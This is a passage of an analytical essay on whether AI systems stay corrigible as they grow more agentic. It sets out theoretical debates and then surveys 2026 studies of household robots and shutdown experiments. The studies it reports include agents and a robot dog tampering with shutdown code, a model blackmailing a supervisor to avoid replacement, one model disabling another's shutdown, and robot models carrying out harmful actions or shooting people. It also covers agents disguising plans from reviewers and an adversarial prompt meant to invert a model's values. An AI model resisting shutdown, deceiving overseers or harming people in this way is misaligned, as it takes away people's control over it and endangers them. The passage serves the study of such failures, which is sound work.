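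Tyre admitted that this surprised him, because he had assumed that intelligence and agency were much more closely connected. He and Yudkowsky had also expected consequentialist reasoning to come before situational awareness, so an AI would already have plans by the time it learned that someone could switch it off. The article therefore treats learning about the switch as the moment when trouble starts. But language models learned about it when they did hardly any planning that the knowledge could affect.

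Tyre now expected off-switch problems once a system was consequentialist enough in pursuing some goal, aware enough of its situation, and capable enough of getting around people and their safeguards. This explains why the models of 2023 were so docile without assuming that they were pretending. But Tyre didn't say how much was "enough", so a pessimist can always say that a docile system hasn't reached the threshold yet. He did say he would consider AI much less dangerous if consequentialist agents never arrived.

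Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines consequentialism in terms of particular actions and outcomes, so a system can be a consequentialist about some things and not others. A chess program chooses moves by their consequences and plays far better than any person, but it searches only among moves on the board, so it never evaluates hiding the computer's power cable. Similarly, a robot could choose its route round the kitchen by its consequences without making any plans about its off switch.

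So a system could become much better at planning without planning about more of the world. According to Tyre, MIRI thinks this can't last, because anything able to do science must plan over long periods, and such planning requires goals that survive changes in circumstances. Tyre didn't know whether this was true, but he expected developers to give agents long-term goals on purpose anyway.

Theories of power-seeking don't settle the question either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that artificial agents will tend to have goals people don't want them to have. One argument for this claim is instrumental convergence, the idea that some goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of others. For example, almost any agent with a task to finish has a reason to stay switched on, so someone who doesn't know its final goals can still predict that it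 will want to stay on, provided it is minimally rational about means. But the argument assumes an agent that has final goals, so it can't show that greater capability produces them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* raises a further possibility, that convergence holds only weakly, or not at all, for the goals advanced AI is likely to have. For example, a robot that only wants the kitchen to be clean by six has no reason to seek power after that.

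### Asking permission in the right words

Tyre expected future agents to be driven by both aims, such as increasing the amount in a bank account, and rules, such as checking with the owner before a large purchase. He predicted that the part of the agent pursuing the aims would find ways round the rules. His example was a persuasive assistant that always asks permission. If a thousand possible courses of action all include asking, it takes the one it expects to achieve its aim. It obeys the rule, but the owner no longer has real control over what it does.

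Suppose Robbie aims to clear as much floor as possible but must ask Harriet before throwing anything away. When it asks about an armchair, it could say that the chair belonged to her grandmother, mention only the woodworm, or make the request when she is late for work. Suppose her chance of agreeing varies between requests along a bell curve with a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Robbie chooses the request it predicts she is most likely to agree to. The table shows how often she then agrees.

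| Correlation between Robbie's predictions and Harriet's real chance of agreeing | Best of 10 requests | Best of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 59% |

Robbie gains from thinking of more requests only if it can predict Harriet's answers, plans about the conversation as well as the furniture, and wants the chair gone more than it wants her to have a real say. Barnett stipulates that the strong robot doesn't meet the last condition. In Tyre's example, the robot has learned to ask but doesn't care why people want it to ask, so Harriet's "yes" becomes one more proxy that fails when the robot optimises for it.

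A household robot would hardly reveal the problem. If Robbie predicts Harriet only roughly and chooses from ten possible requests, she agrees to 35% of the requests Robbie makes instead of 30%. If she compared two months with 200 requests in each, a difference of that size could easily be chance. It could also be innocent, since Tyre pointed out that more capable systems make better plans, so people should accept more of them. Harriet couldn't tell from the figures whether Robbie was making better plans or getting better at getting its way. She can also look at the armchair herself, whereas someone who has to approve a superintelligence's plan for a national pension system depends much more on how the superintelligence describes it.

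Tyre therefore expected little of this effect until systems were very capable. He conceded that his claim would be weaker without superhuman persuasion, but thought a powerful consequentialist would find other gaps in people's oversight. He thought preventing this would take more than a rule about asking permission. Developers would have to make the agent sincerely indifferent to whether people said yes or no, or give it an active goal of serving their interests.

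### Whether anyone needs to build the dangerous kind

Barnett thought the article was correct only in a trivial sense. A consequentialist agent may resist correction by definition, but GPT-4 wasn't one, and he saw no need to build such an agent. He thought developers already had a rough method for making helpful, corrigible assistants, and that it seemed to scale well, perhaps to human level or slightly beyond. If those assistants can do the work, including alignment research, people can use them instead of building the dangerous agents.

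This depends on the assistants being competitive, which is easy to imagine in a house, where Robbie might need to ask two questions a day. But suppose a company's assistant makes 200 decisions during a job, and a manager spends ten minutes approving each one. The approvals take more than 33 hours, while a rival whose agent asks about only five decisions spends 50 minutes. The company could train its assistant to ask only about important decisions, but the manager would then have to trust the assistant to identify them.

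The commenter who debated Barnett about language models was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. He answered that nobody knew how to "just create the corrigible AIs". He expected developers to make AI much more agentic next. He thought the existing ways of instilling corrigibility, which he summed up as prompting and imperfect training, would probably not work on these more agentic systems, though he allowed that they might.

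Kokotajlo suggested testing the optimistic view by writing a detailed scenario. It would start with a much better version of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that had a language model pursue a goal by repeatedly prompting itself. Developers keep training this system on long, varied tasks in difficult environments. The writer has to specify what instructions the system gets about corrigibility and what its training rewards. By the end, the system is at least somewhat better than people at everything and has to design its own successor. Kokotajlo was writing such scenarios himself because he thought good and bad versions would help him decide how likely each was.

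Training on long tasks rewards a system for finishing them, and asking for permission or being shut down can delay or prevent that. If Robbie's makers reward it for every room it finishes, it may also learn to avoid the person who could stop it halfway.

Kokotajlo thought language models were good news. Developers had previously been expected to train an agent on harder and harder video games and simulated worlds before releasing it into the real world. By the time such an agent seemed friendly, it might already be plotting. Language models gained general knowledge first, with agency still to come. This gave researchers more time to study how the models work. It also let them use weaker models to monitor stronger ones and read the models' written reasoning. Barnett agreed with almost all of this, but the two disagreed about whether the assistants would stay obedient through the training that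 turned them into agents.

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer, doubted that the assistants were even relevant. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, from December 2023, he argued that the algorithms in a language model need not resemble those of a general intelligence, so its limitations need not carry over. His model was humans, who can plot and deceive, and who get much better at steering the world towards their goals as their intelligence increases. Turner, on the other hand, gave at least a 50% chance that the systems that transform the world would be a natural outgrowth of language models with some extra software around them, as he wrote in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*

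If Ruthenis is right, whether a language model obeys is not evidence of whether a superintelligence would. Humans are also a doubtful guide, because their ancestors had hunger and fear long before they had much intelligence. The human case therefore doesn't show that intelligence gives rise to lasting desires in a system that starts without them.

Some people who train language models also object that the theory describes an AI pursuing a single narrow goal, while real models are psychologically much more complicated. A critic answered that it doesn't matter what comes naturally to a particular AI, because choosing actions by their consequences is a very powerful way to get things done. That is a good reason to expect developers to want agents that work this way, but a weaker reason to expect an agent to acquire goals that nobody wanted.

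### Superintelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler (2019) offered an earlier and more detailed version of Barnett's hope that we can avoid building the dangerous agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a mind inside a rational agent, which began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He started instead from how people produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is to provide services by performing tasks. Together these services could amount to superintelligence. In his account, agents are one kind of product among others, and progress doesn't depend on them.

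In a house, one service might identify a stain, another recommend a treatment and a third plan a route to the cupboard. Each would take a request, return a result and stop. The route planner compares routes by how well they reach the cupboard, so its plans don't involve its own off switch. Once it has returned a route, shutting it down wouldn't interrupt any unfinished work. If superintelligent services worked like this, nobody would need to extend Robbie's obedience to a single, vastly more capable robot.

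In *Drexler on AI risk* (2019), the blogger Peter McCluskey saw Drexler's proposal as an extension of normal software engineering, in which programmers build components with narrow goals. He thought it could preserve corrigibility and reduce the risk that the first general AI takes over the world. But he was very uncertain, and he conceded that such services might be slower to develop and less powerful than an AI that improves itself. Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler over several months, called the ideas important in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) but was sceptical of many of its conclusions.

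One critic thought unified agents would have a commercial advantage. Services could do everything the productive economy needs, but a person who just wants more money would pay a great deal for an agent that can earn it by any means, with hardly any supervision. Another pointed out that safe services don't remove other people's agents, so someone would have to use the services to find and contain those agents as they kept appearing.

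Splitting up the work may also leave part of Tyre's problem unsolved. If Harriet gets a thousand refurnishing plans from a service and picks the one that sounds best, she and the service are together searching for a plan she will approve, much as the persuasive assistant did. That plan may sound good because its description leaves out its faults. But the service has no stake in her choice and won't try to stop her from changing her mind, so this arrangement seems considerably safer than the assistant.

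Barnett revised the proposal for comprehensive AI services (CAIS) in June 2023, in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*. He still agreed with much of it, but thought it had neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. He had understood Drexler to mean that each task in the economy would have its own model, trained from scratch. He didn't blame Drexler for this, since the report came out before GPT-2. He also credited Drexler with predicting millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a single entity. When a reader questioned this, Barnett answered that a general model can still do specialised work, as general human assistants do.

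But foundation models weaken the proposal's safety argument. A stain-removal service has a narrow job, but if it is built on a general model, it may also have learned a lot about persuasion and off switches. Its good behaviour then depends on its not using most of what it has learned.

### How long agents now pursue a goal

By 2026, "barely consequentialist" no longer described the best language models well. In Chen's study of automated alignment research, copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on another problem. Both models chose actions for their expected effect on a result and tried something else when the result was poor, which is most of what Tyre meant by consequentialism. A few of the Opus copies tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, much as Tyre's assistant chooses its words.

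However, a long run can consist of many short tasks. Each experiment took about half an hour and ended with a score, so the agents never had to work for weeks without feedback. Researchers often measure an agent's horizon instead of the length of its run. The horizon is the length of task the agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

In a comment included in a 2025 copy of *All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*, Kokotajlo discussed whether the trend in horizons must eventually become faster than exponential. It must if human-level AI requires an unlimited horizon, because steady doubling will never reach one. If some finite horizon already matches the best humans, steady doubling is enough, but nobody knows how long that horizon is. He had become less convinced by this argument and more interested in the intuition that going from one hour to ten is inherently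 harder than going from one year to ten. If that is right, agents could move quickly from tasks of months to tasks of years, and the half-agentic period that would best test Barnett's forecast could be short.

Barnett predicted that models would become significantly more agentic, and Tyre and Kokotajlo predicted that developers would deliberately train agents for long tasks. The agents of 2026 match both predictions. But developers have turned the assistants themselves into agents, so Barnett can no longer dismiss consequentialist agents as something nobody needs to build. He can still argue that people give these agents their goals, and that corrigible assistants were competitive enough for developers to build on.

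Tyre's defence of the Arbital article has also become harder to use. It explained the docility of models that hardly planned at all, so it can't explain docility in agents that plan for two days. If such agents let people stop them even when stopping ruins the job, a pessimist has to say that "enough" consequentialism means much more than planning for two days. MIRI's claim about science is also harder to defend, since Opus did some science. But Opus's job had a fixed score and a time limit, and the study wasn't designed to test whether any goal outlasted the job. Drexler's picture fits fairly well, since many copies did bounded jobs, except that every copy was a general system.

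### A finding that would settle it

One forum member proposed testing corrigibility in an agent like AutoGPT. The experimenter tells the agent in every prompt to be obedient and corrigible, gives it a goal and lets it run, then pauses it and inserts a report that the user is trying to shut it down. If the agent plans to allow the shutdown and carries out that plan, that is evidence of some corrigibility. But the experiment can't show whether more capable agents acquire lasting goals of their own, because it tests one system with one goal that the experimenter gave it.

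To settle that, researchers would have to test whether a robot keeps pursuing a goal after its owner cancels it. Suppose Harriet tells Robbie to forget about the armchair, and a week later asks it to make room for a piano. If Robbie keeps recommending layouts that exclude the armchair, even when better ones include it, the old goal has probably persisted. Researchers could run the same test on increasingly capable agents, with jobs lasting from an hour to several months. If cancelled goals persisted more often as capability and job length increased, and nobody had trained the agents to keep them, Tyre and Kokotajlo would be right that the robot is a poor model of a superintelligence. If cancelled goals almost never persisted, even in agents that planned better than people over months, Barnett would have strong evidence that capability doesn't bring persistent goals.

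To study the permission problem separately, researchers could show some people the agent's own request and others a complete, neutral account of the same plan. If 80% agree to the request but only 50% agree after reading the full account, the agent's wording caused the difference. If this gap grew as agents became more capable, that would support Tyre's prediction about rules. The comparison works only while somebody understands the plan well enough to write the neutral account, which is easy for a plan involving an armchair but may be impossible for a superintelligence's plans.

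## How close present robots come to the description

Nobody seems to have built Robbie yet, so these tests can't be run on him. Barnett allowed until 2029 for this, and the home robots of late 2026 fall well short of even his first description. They finish too few chores without help, and the language models that control some robots don't reliably follow moral constraints or allow shutdown.

### What home robots do without help

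NEO, from the company 1X, is one of the first humanoid robots made for the home. It is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X promises in *NEO Home Robot* that owners can give it a list of chores, such as folding laundry and organising shelves, and come back to a cleaner house. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot through it remotely.

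In an early press test described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. It nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset was steering all these movements, so the test did not show what NEO's AI could do. The first owners' robots will do only basic tasks on their own, and NEO's maker, 1X, has blocked cooking completely. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could open a door unaided but probably couldn't handle tasks longer than about 30 seconds. NEO runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026).

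It's unclear how often owners will need the experts. In August 2026, 1X was planning deliveries by December but had not specified which functions would work without human help, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. An owner has to schedule each session and give the expert access, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a person is in control. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree has also told customers that most tasks will need remote operation at first, according to BGR. If an expert steers the robot round a vase, that shows the expert's judgement, so an owner who wants to learn how the robot itself behaves has to exclude the hours when an expert was in control.

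The clearest result for unaided work comes from Figure, a Californian company. In September 2026 it reported that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never seen (Market Business News, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They had practised these chores elsewhere. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9% of trials.

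This is fast progress, but Barnett's robot has to work reliably almost anywhere. A robot with a 56% chance of finishing each chore, independently of the others, would finish all three on fewer than one day in five. A robot can also finish a chore but cause side effects, such as knocking over a lamp while making the bed. Figure tested its own product, and it cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

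Demonstrations look better than this. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two humanoids tidy a bedroom and make the bed in under two minutes. *π0.5* describes an earlier robot that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released models that can walk a humanoid around a cluttered room and carry out tasks lasting several minutes. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, acknowledged that the robots still had to get faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called such machines "still far from ready for the home".

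### Constitutions for robots

DeepMind's robots use two models. A reasoning model monitors the room, talks with people and plans the steps, and an action model turns each step into movements. Because the reasoning model can process ordinary language, developers can write moral constraints as sentences and include them in its instructions. A set of these rules is called a robot constitution. Turner's whitelist needed an entry for every acceptable change, whereas with a rule against harming people, the model has to infer which actions would harm someone.

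Ahn and colleagues wrote an early robot constitution by hand, and the model controlling the robot used it to criticise its own plans. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) thought a hand-written list would miss too many unusual dangers, so in *SciFi-Benchmark* they had a language model generate rules from science fiction. The model recalled moments in 824 books, films and other works when a machine made an important decision. For each moment it wrote a question, the machine's decision and some alternatives, which produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. In one question, the computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey* has killed an astronaut and must decide whether to let his crewmate back into the ship.

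People then labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions as desirable, undesirable or neutral. The researchers gave the model each answer and asked whether it violated the constitution. If there was no constitution, they asked whether the answer was desirable, which they admit is a vaguer question. A model's score is the percentage of answers on which its verdict matches the human one. The main results cover only the 189 answers on which all the human labellers agreed, so they leave out the hardest cases. The researchers also repeated the test with an adversarial prompt meant to reverse the model's idea of good and bad. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

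| Constitution | Normal prompt | Adversarial prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| One line about doing what is best for humanity | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| The Three Laws after one automatic amendment | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction after ten rounds of amendment | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that modern models with constitutions are well aligned with human values, and their summary reports scores of 95.8% normally and 92.3% under an adversarial prompt. These scores come from different constitutions. The amended Three Laws scored 95.8% normally but only 45.0% under the adversarial prompt, and the constitution that scored 92.3% under that prompt is about as long as a short novel. The researchers suggest that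 a short, general rule relies on the model's own sense of what is good, while a long, specific one leaves less to interpretation. A one-line constitution would therefore give little protection if the model's values were wrong.

In one set of questions, which comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI that makes paperclips is considering using people as raw material. The approved answers spare the people, but a system waiting for a chance to take over would presumably choose an approved answer too.

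DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark uses more realistic material, including photographs from robots and hospital injury reports. Sermanet and colleagues found that constitutions derived from science fiction were among the best performers. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents the second version, which tests whether models know that a box may be too heavy to lift, or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Some questions use generated videos in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model identifies the danger as electric shock and calculates that the last moment to intervene is at 3.5 seconds.

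A newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to a robot's work. According to Parada, it measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls involving the action model, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

### Judging a scene and acting in it

Someone who writes a question about coffee and a child has already picked out the two things that matter, but a robot carrying coffee through a kitchen has to notice the child for itself, while it is busy with something else and nobody is asking about safety. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the robot makes the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. The roboticist George Pappas, quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, says a robot has to recognise when "what's in the room" makes a reasonable request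 dangerous.

Refusing is often the wrong response as well. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) discusses household tasks in which the instruction is harmless and the danger arises as the scene changes. The robot has to deal with the danger and then finish the job. If Harriet asks Robbie to cook dinner and a tea towel slides towards the flame, he should move the towel and carry on cooking.

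Robots do badly even when the instruction itself is harmful. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a test in which the best of eight systems rejected only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. In another test, many systems identified hazards but didn't account for them in their plans.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) used RoboHarm, a benchmark of harmful instructions for a robot, to compare the same models in conversation and in control of a two-armed robot. Seven leading models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18–25% when they controlled a simulated version of the robot. The refusal rate stayed low even when the researchers told the models what the objects were, so failure to recognize the objects can't be the whole explanation.

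The results on the real robot were similar. Six models that directed the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that controlled its joints refused in 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Sun and colleagues found from the transcripts that some models missed the hazard, some named it without working out what would follow, and some identified the harm and acted anyway.

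ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku* reported on 300 RoboHarm trials with a real robot arm. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 instructions to stab a realistic baby doll, but only one of 80 instructions whose danger was less obvious. When told to put a screwdriver in a toaster, Fable succeeded in six of 20 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in seven. In the rest, they tried but failed. ČT24 pointed out that clumsiness will no longer prevent harm as robots become more dexterous. This makes it a clear example of what Garrabrant meant by a safeguard that is not robust to scaling up.

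*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers an explanation for this behaviour. In a widely used control program, every call to the model returns one movement towards the user's goal, and no step checks whether the robot should do the task at all. On real hardware, Astra refused two of 100 harmful RoboHarm instructions and carried out 60, including 17 of the 20 involving the doll. In three further household tasks, it refused none of 15 harmful instructions and completed four. One was to put a knife in a toy basket that children reach into, which a leading model refuses to do when asked whether it would. The paper proposes a safety check that would have stopped all 15 instructions without flagging any of the harmless ones used for comparison.

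These results count against Barnett's claim that GPT-4 both understands people's intentions and acts on them most of the time. The models here often recognize an action as harmful in conversation, then carry it out when controlling a robot. Only the setting changed between the two tests, not the models' capability, yet their good behaviour did not carry over. That makes it harder to assume that values will carry over to a much more capable system.

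But developers had taught these refusals mainly in text, so training with robots might correct much of the problem. The proposed check also supports LeCun's view that engineers can find a fault and add a guardrail. However, Barnett's strong robot needs to keep to its constraints on its own. If a robot stops only because a separate check intervenes, that isn't evidence that it would keep to its constraints without the check.

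Earlier studies also found that robots' models accepted harmful requests. According to Lindahl (2025), models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* explains that the researchers based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports of technology-based abuse. The researchers also called for independent safety certification like that in aviation. Barez and his colleagues got robots to do hazardous things using only text prompts, though the same systems easily rejected openly malicious commands.

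In one simulation, some models shot people although nobody had asked them to. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes tests in which each model was told only to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued with the delivery. Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a warehouse worker in 20 of 30 runs. Some people might defend the second shooting, but the first is the same kind of failure as shoving the toddler aside to reach the stain, with lethal force. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. The models differed so much that one robot's good conduct would be weak evidence about a robot running a different model.

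### The robot dog that edited its shutdown code

Barnett's robot must also let its owner switch it off. In February 2026, Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* described a test of this on a robot dog. A language model controlled the dog's movements, using its camera to patrol a room. Pressing a red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the dog down on its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by changing the code that carried it out. It did this in three of ten trials with the physical dog and in 52 of 100 simulated ones.

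With three cases of resistance in only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It could even be the same as in simulation, because a robot dog that resists 52% of the time would resist in three or fewer of ten trials about one time in seven. The physical trials therefore show that resistance can happen on a real robot, but not how often, and they are no evidence that a physical robot dog resists less often than a simulated one.

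The patrol also makes the result harder to interpret. Shutdown would have interrupted it, so the model may have resisted only to finish the task. Or it may have interpreted its orders to patrol as taking priority over the button. Researchers have the same dispute about software agents. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that such agents sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. Google DeepMind researchers attributed this result to ambiguous instructions, according to BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*.

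When Palisade Research explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown, the model resisted less often, but it still sometimes resisted in simulation. Confusion about priorities therefore probably explains some of the behaviour, but apparently not all. A useful test would be to press the button after the dog has finished its patrol. If the model then left the code alone, the unfinished task would probably be the cause of its earlier resistance.

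Which explanation is right hardly matters for Barnett's description, because a household robot nearly always has something left to do. Its owner must be able to stop it halfway through the washing-up without first having to explain that she means it.

### Stopping a robot that can't object

The dog could interfere because its red button worked through software that the model could edit. A hardware stop, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors, would have stopped it every time, as long as the dog couldn't reach the switch or its wiring. This kind of stop works whether or not the robot accepts being stopped.

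*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes emergency stops as common practice even in laboratories. A stop button on the robot is awkward if the robot moves around, so the researchers left its motors idle by default and it moved only while an operator held down a button. In early tests, however, the robot sometimes kept moving after it should have stopped, though nothing in it was resisting shutdown. The motor controller was still following the last command it had received, for example because the robot had gone out of range just before the stop command arrived.

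A stop button can also fail because of the person holding it. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes workshops where dancers moved with robot arms. One operator pressed her red button as an arm came close to a dancer's thigh, then was unsure whether she had pressed it properly. She had also worried about stopping the robot while the dancer was having a great time. A household robot's owner might similarly hesitate to stop it halfway through making a birthday cake.

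Some robots also stop by themselves when people come near. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. But stopping depends on the model noticing the person, and Google DeepMind warns that its feature for detecting people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Barez wants protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

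Every household robot should have such a brake, but its success would be no evidence about superintelligence. Cutting the power would stop a robot that wanted to stay on just as well as one that didn't mind stopping, so a successful stop wouldn't help us distinguish them. The brake also works only because the robot isn't capable enough to get around it. A superintelligence might persuade people not to press the button, or already be running on computers that the button doesn't control.

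A household robot disposed to let people stop it could provide some evidence about aligning a superintelligence, because its obedience wouldn't depend on its being weak. The off-switch game is an attempt to explain this disposition mathematically. But people can observe it only when the robot is able to interfere with its off switch and knows that it can. If 1X sold a million robots with tamper-proof switches and none ever resisted, people still wouldn't know whether the robots were willing to be stopped.

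To measure how often a household robot resists being shut down, researchers would need a test like Palisade's, with a switch the robot could disable and a separate hardware stop in case it did. If the robot left the switch alone in all of 300 independent trials, its true rate of resistance under those conditions would probably be below 1%. Palisade's simulated dog resisted in about half of its trials.

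## Whether obedience held as AI agents became more capable

In 2023 Barnett predicted that language models would become much more agentic within a few years and stay roughly as corrigible as they were. They have become much more agentic. Nobody has built Robbie, so most of the evidence on whether models have stayed roughly as corrigible comes from software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by issuing commands.

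Software agents are the best available stand-in for household robots. The same general models now control some robots, including the robot dog that edited its shutdown code. Software agents also work alone for hours, and a researcher can stop one at a thousand different moments, which would be impractical with a humanoid.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Models that refuse a harmful request in conversation often carry it out when they control a robot's arms, so good behavior in conversation may not carry over to housework. Much of the agents' work is programming or hacking, which has no close equivalent in housework. An agent also depends on other software to act. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the law of halting AI systems, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and a separate program sends it. A model that resists shutdown also has to act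 through such a program, so whoever controls the program's permissions can limit what the model does.

### Shutdown with the work unfinished

The largest study of shutdown is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. David Thorstad describes the design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the agent received a warning that the next use of the command would start a script that deactivated the model. To obey, the agent had to run the command and lose its chance of finishing. It could instead tamper with the script, and the researchers counted it as resisting if it answered later problems.

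The models differed a great deal. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. A sentence in the user's message telling them to allow it cut the rate to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted much more often, and its behaviour depended heavily on the instruction's wording and placement. The table combines Thorstad's figures with those in News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user says anything.

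| What Grok 4 was told | Resistance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about allowing shutdown | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown (user's message) | 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task (user's message) | 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction (user's message) | 2% |
| Allow shutdown (system prompt) | 97% |

The last figure is the highest that Schlatter and colleagues found for any model explicitly told not to interfere, with a sampling error of only about one percentage point. It's also the most worrying for a household robot. A manufacturer would naturally put the rule about the off switch in the robot's standing instructions, so that Harriet never has to mention it, and the models were consistently less likely to obey the rule when it was placed there.

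Thorstad gives several reasons not to conclude too much. The agents were doing maths problems and endangered nobody, all the trials used one kind of task, and one of the thirteen models accounts for most of the resistance that remained when instructions were clear. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

### Confusion about which order comes first

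Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the reasoning inside models, thought the agents were mainly confused, because the user had asked for answers to all the problems and had also asked them to allow a shutdown that made this impossible. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version.

The team used a stricter standard than Schlatter and colleagues, counting anything except immediately running the command as disobedience, even if the agent only looked around or tried to hand in its answers early. By that standard, Gemini obeyed 7% of the time when nobody had mentioned shutdown beforehand, and 84% when the user had said to allow it. In the remaining 16%, finishing the task or saving its progress always appeared in its written reasoning.

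The team then told Gemini that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else, and that it should allow it by continuing to run the command. Gemini obeyed all 1,000 times. It did so again when the message added that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, which should provoke any wish to survive. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also obeyed in 500 trials of each version.

In the most useful test, the shutdown came after the agent had handed in its answers, which is like pressing the robot dog's button after its patrol. All three models then obeyed every time under the original instructions, which suggests that the unfinished work had caused the resistance.

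In a small one-week replication published by BlueDot, a researcher ran o4-mini 100 times with Schlatter's wording and found about 15% resistance. That is lower than the original study's 23.4%, though the smaller sample could account for the difference. Another 100 runs with wording modelled on Google DeepMind's produced no resistance. A true rate of up to about 3% could easily produce that result, so the clearer orders greatly reduced resistance but may not have eliminated it. Google DeepMind also found that the clarified instructions from Schlatter's team worked less well than its own.

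A commenter on the Google DeepMind study thought it addressed the wrong worry. The worry had always been instrumental convergence, in which agents resist shutdown because staying on helps them achieve their goals, not because they love existing. In the commenter's view, the agents did notice that staying on would help them, but clear instructions outweighed this. The commenter added that an instruction about shutdown would not stop an agent from, for example, reporting its user to the government.

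Someone replied that an agent may resist shutdown because it would spoil the agent's particular job, or because training has left the agent with a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the job. The maths experiment gives evidence only of the first. The commenter answered that no general tendency was needed, because an agent that thinks harder about more kinds of job will find more of them that shutdown would spoil.

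The reply is right about what the experiment can show, but the distinction matters less for Robbie, who has a job to do nearly all day. Two other sets of experiments suggest that confusion isn't the only cause of bad behaviour around shutdown. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in about 84% of cases, according to News Ghana. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reports that the blackmail continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts.

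The other experiments gave a model the chance to protect a second model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the second model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when their past interactions had been good. One of the researchers told Fortune that the prompts never stressed the importance of completing a goal. This matters because a Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappears without such language, and that businesses hardly ever use it.

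### Seven newer models

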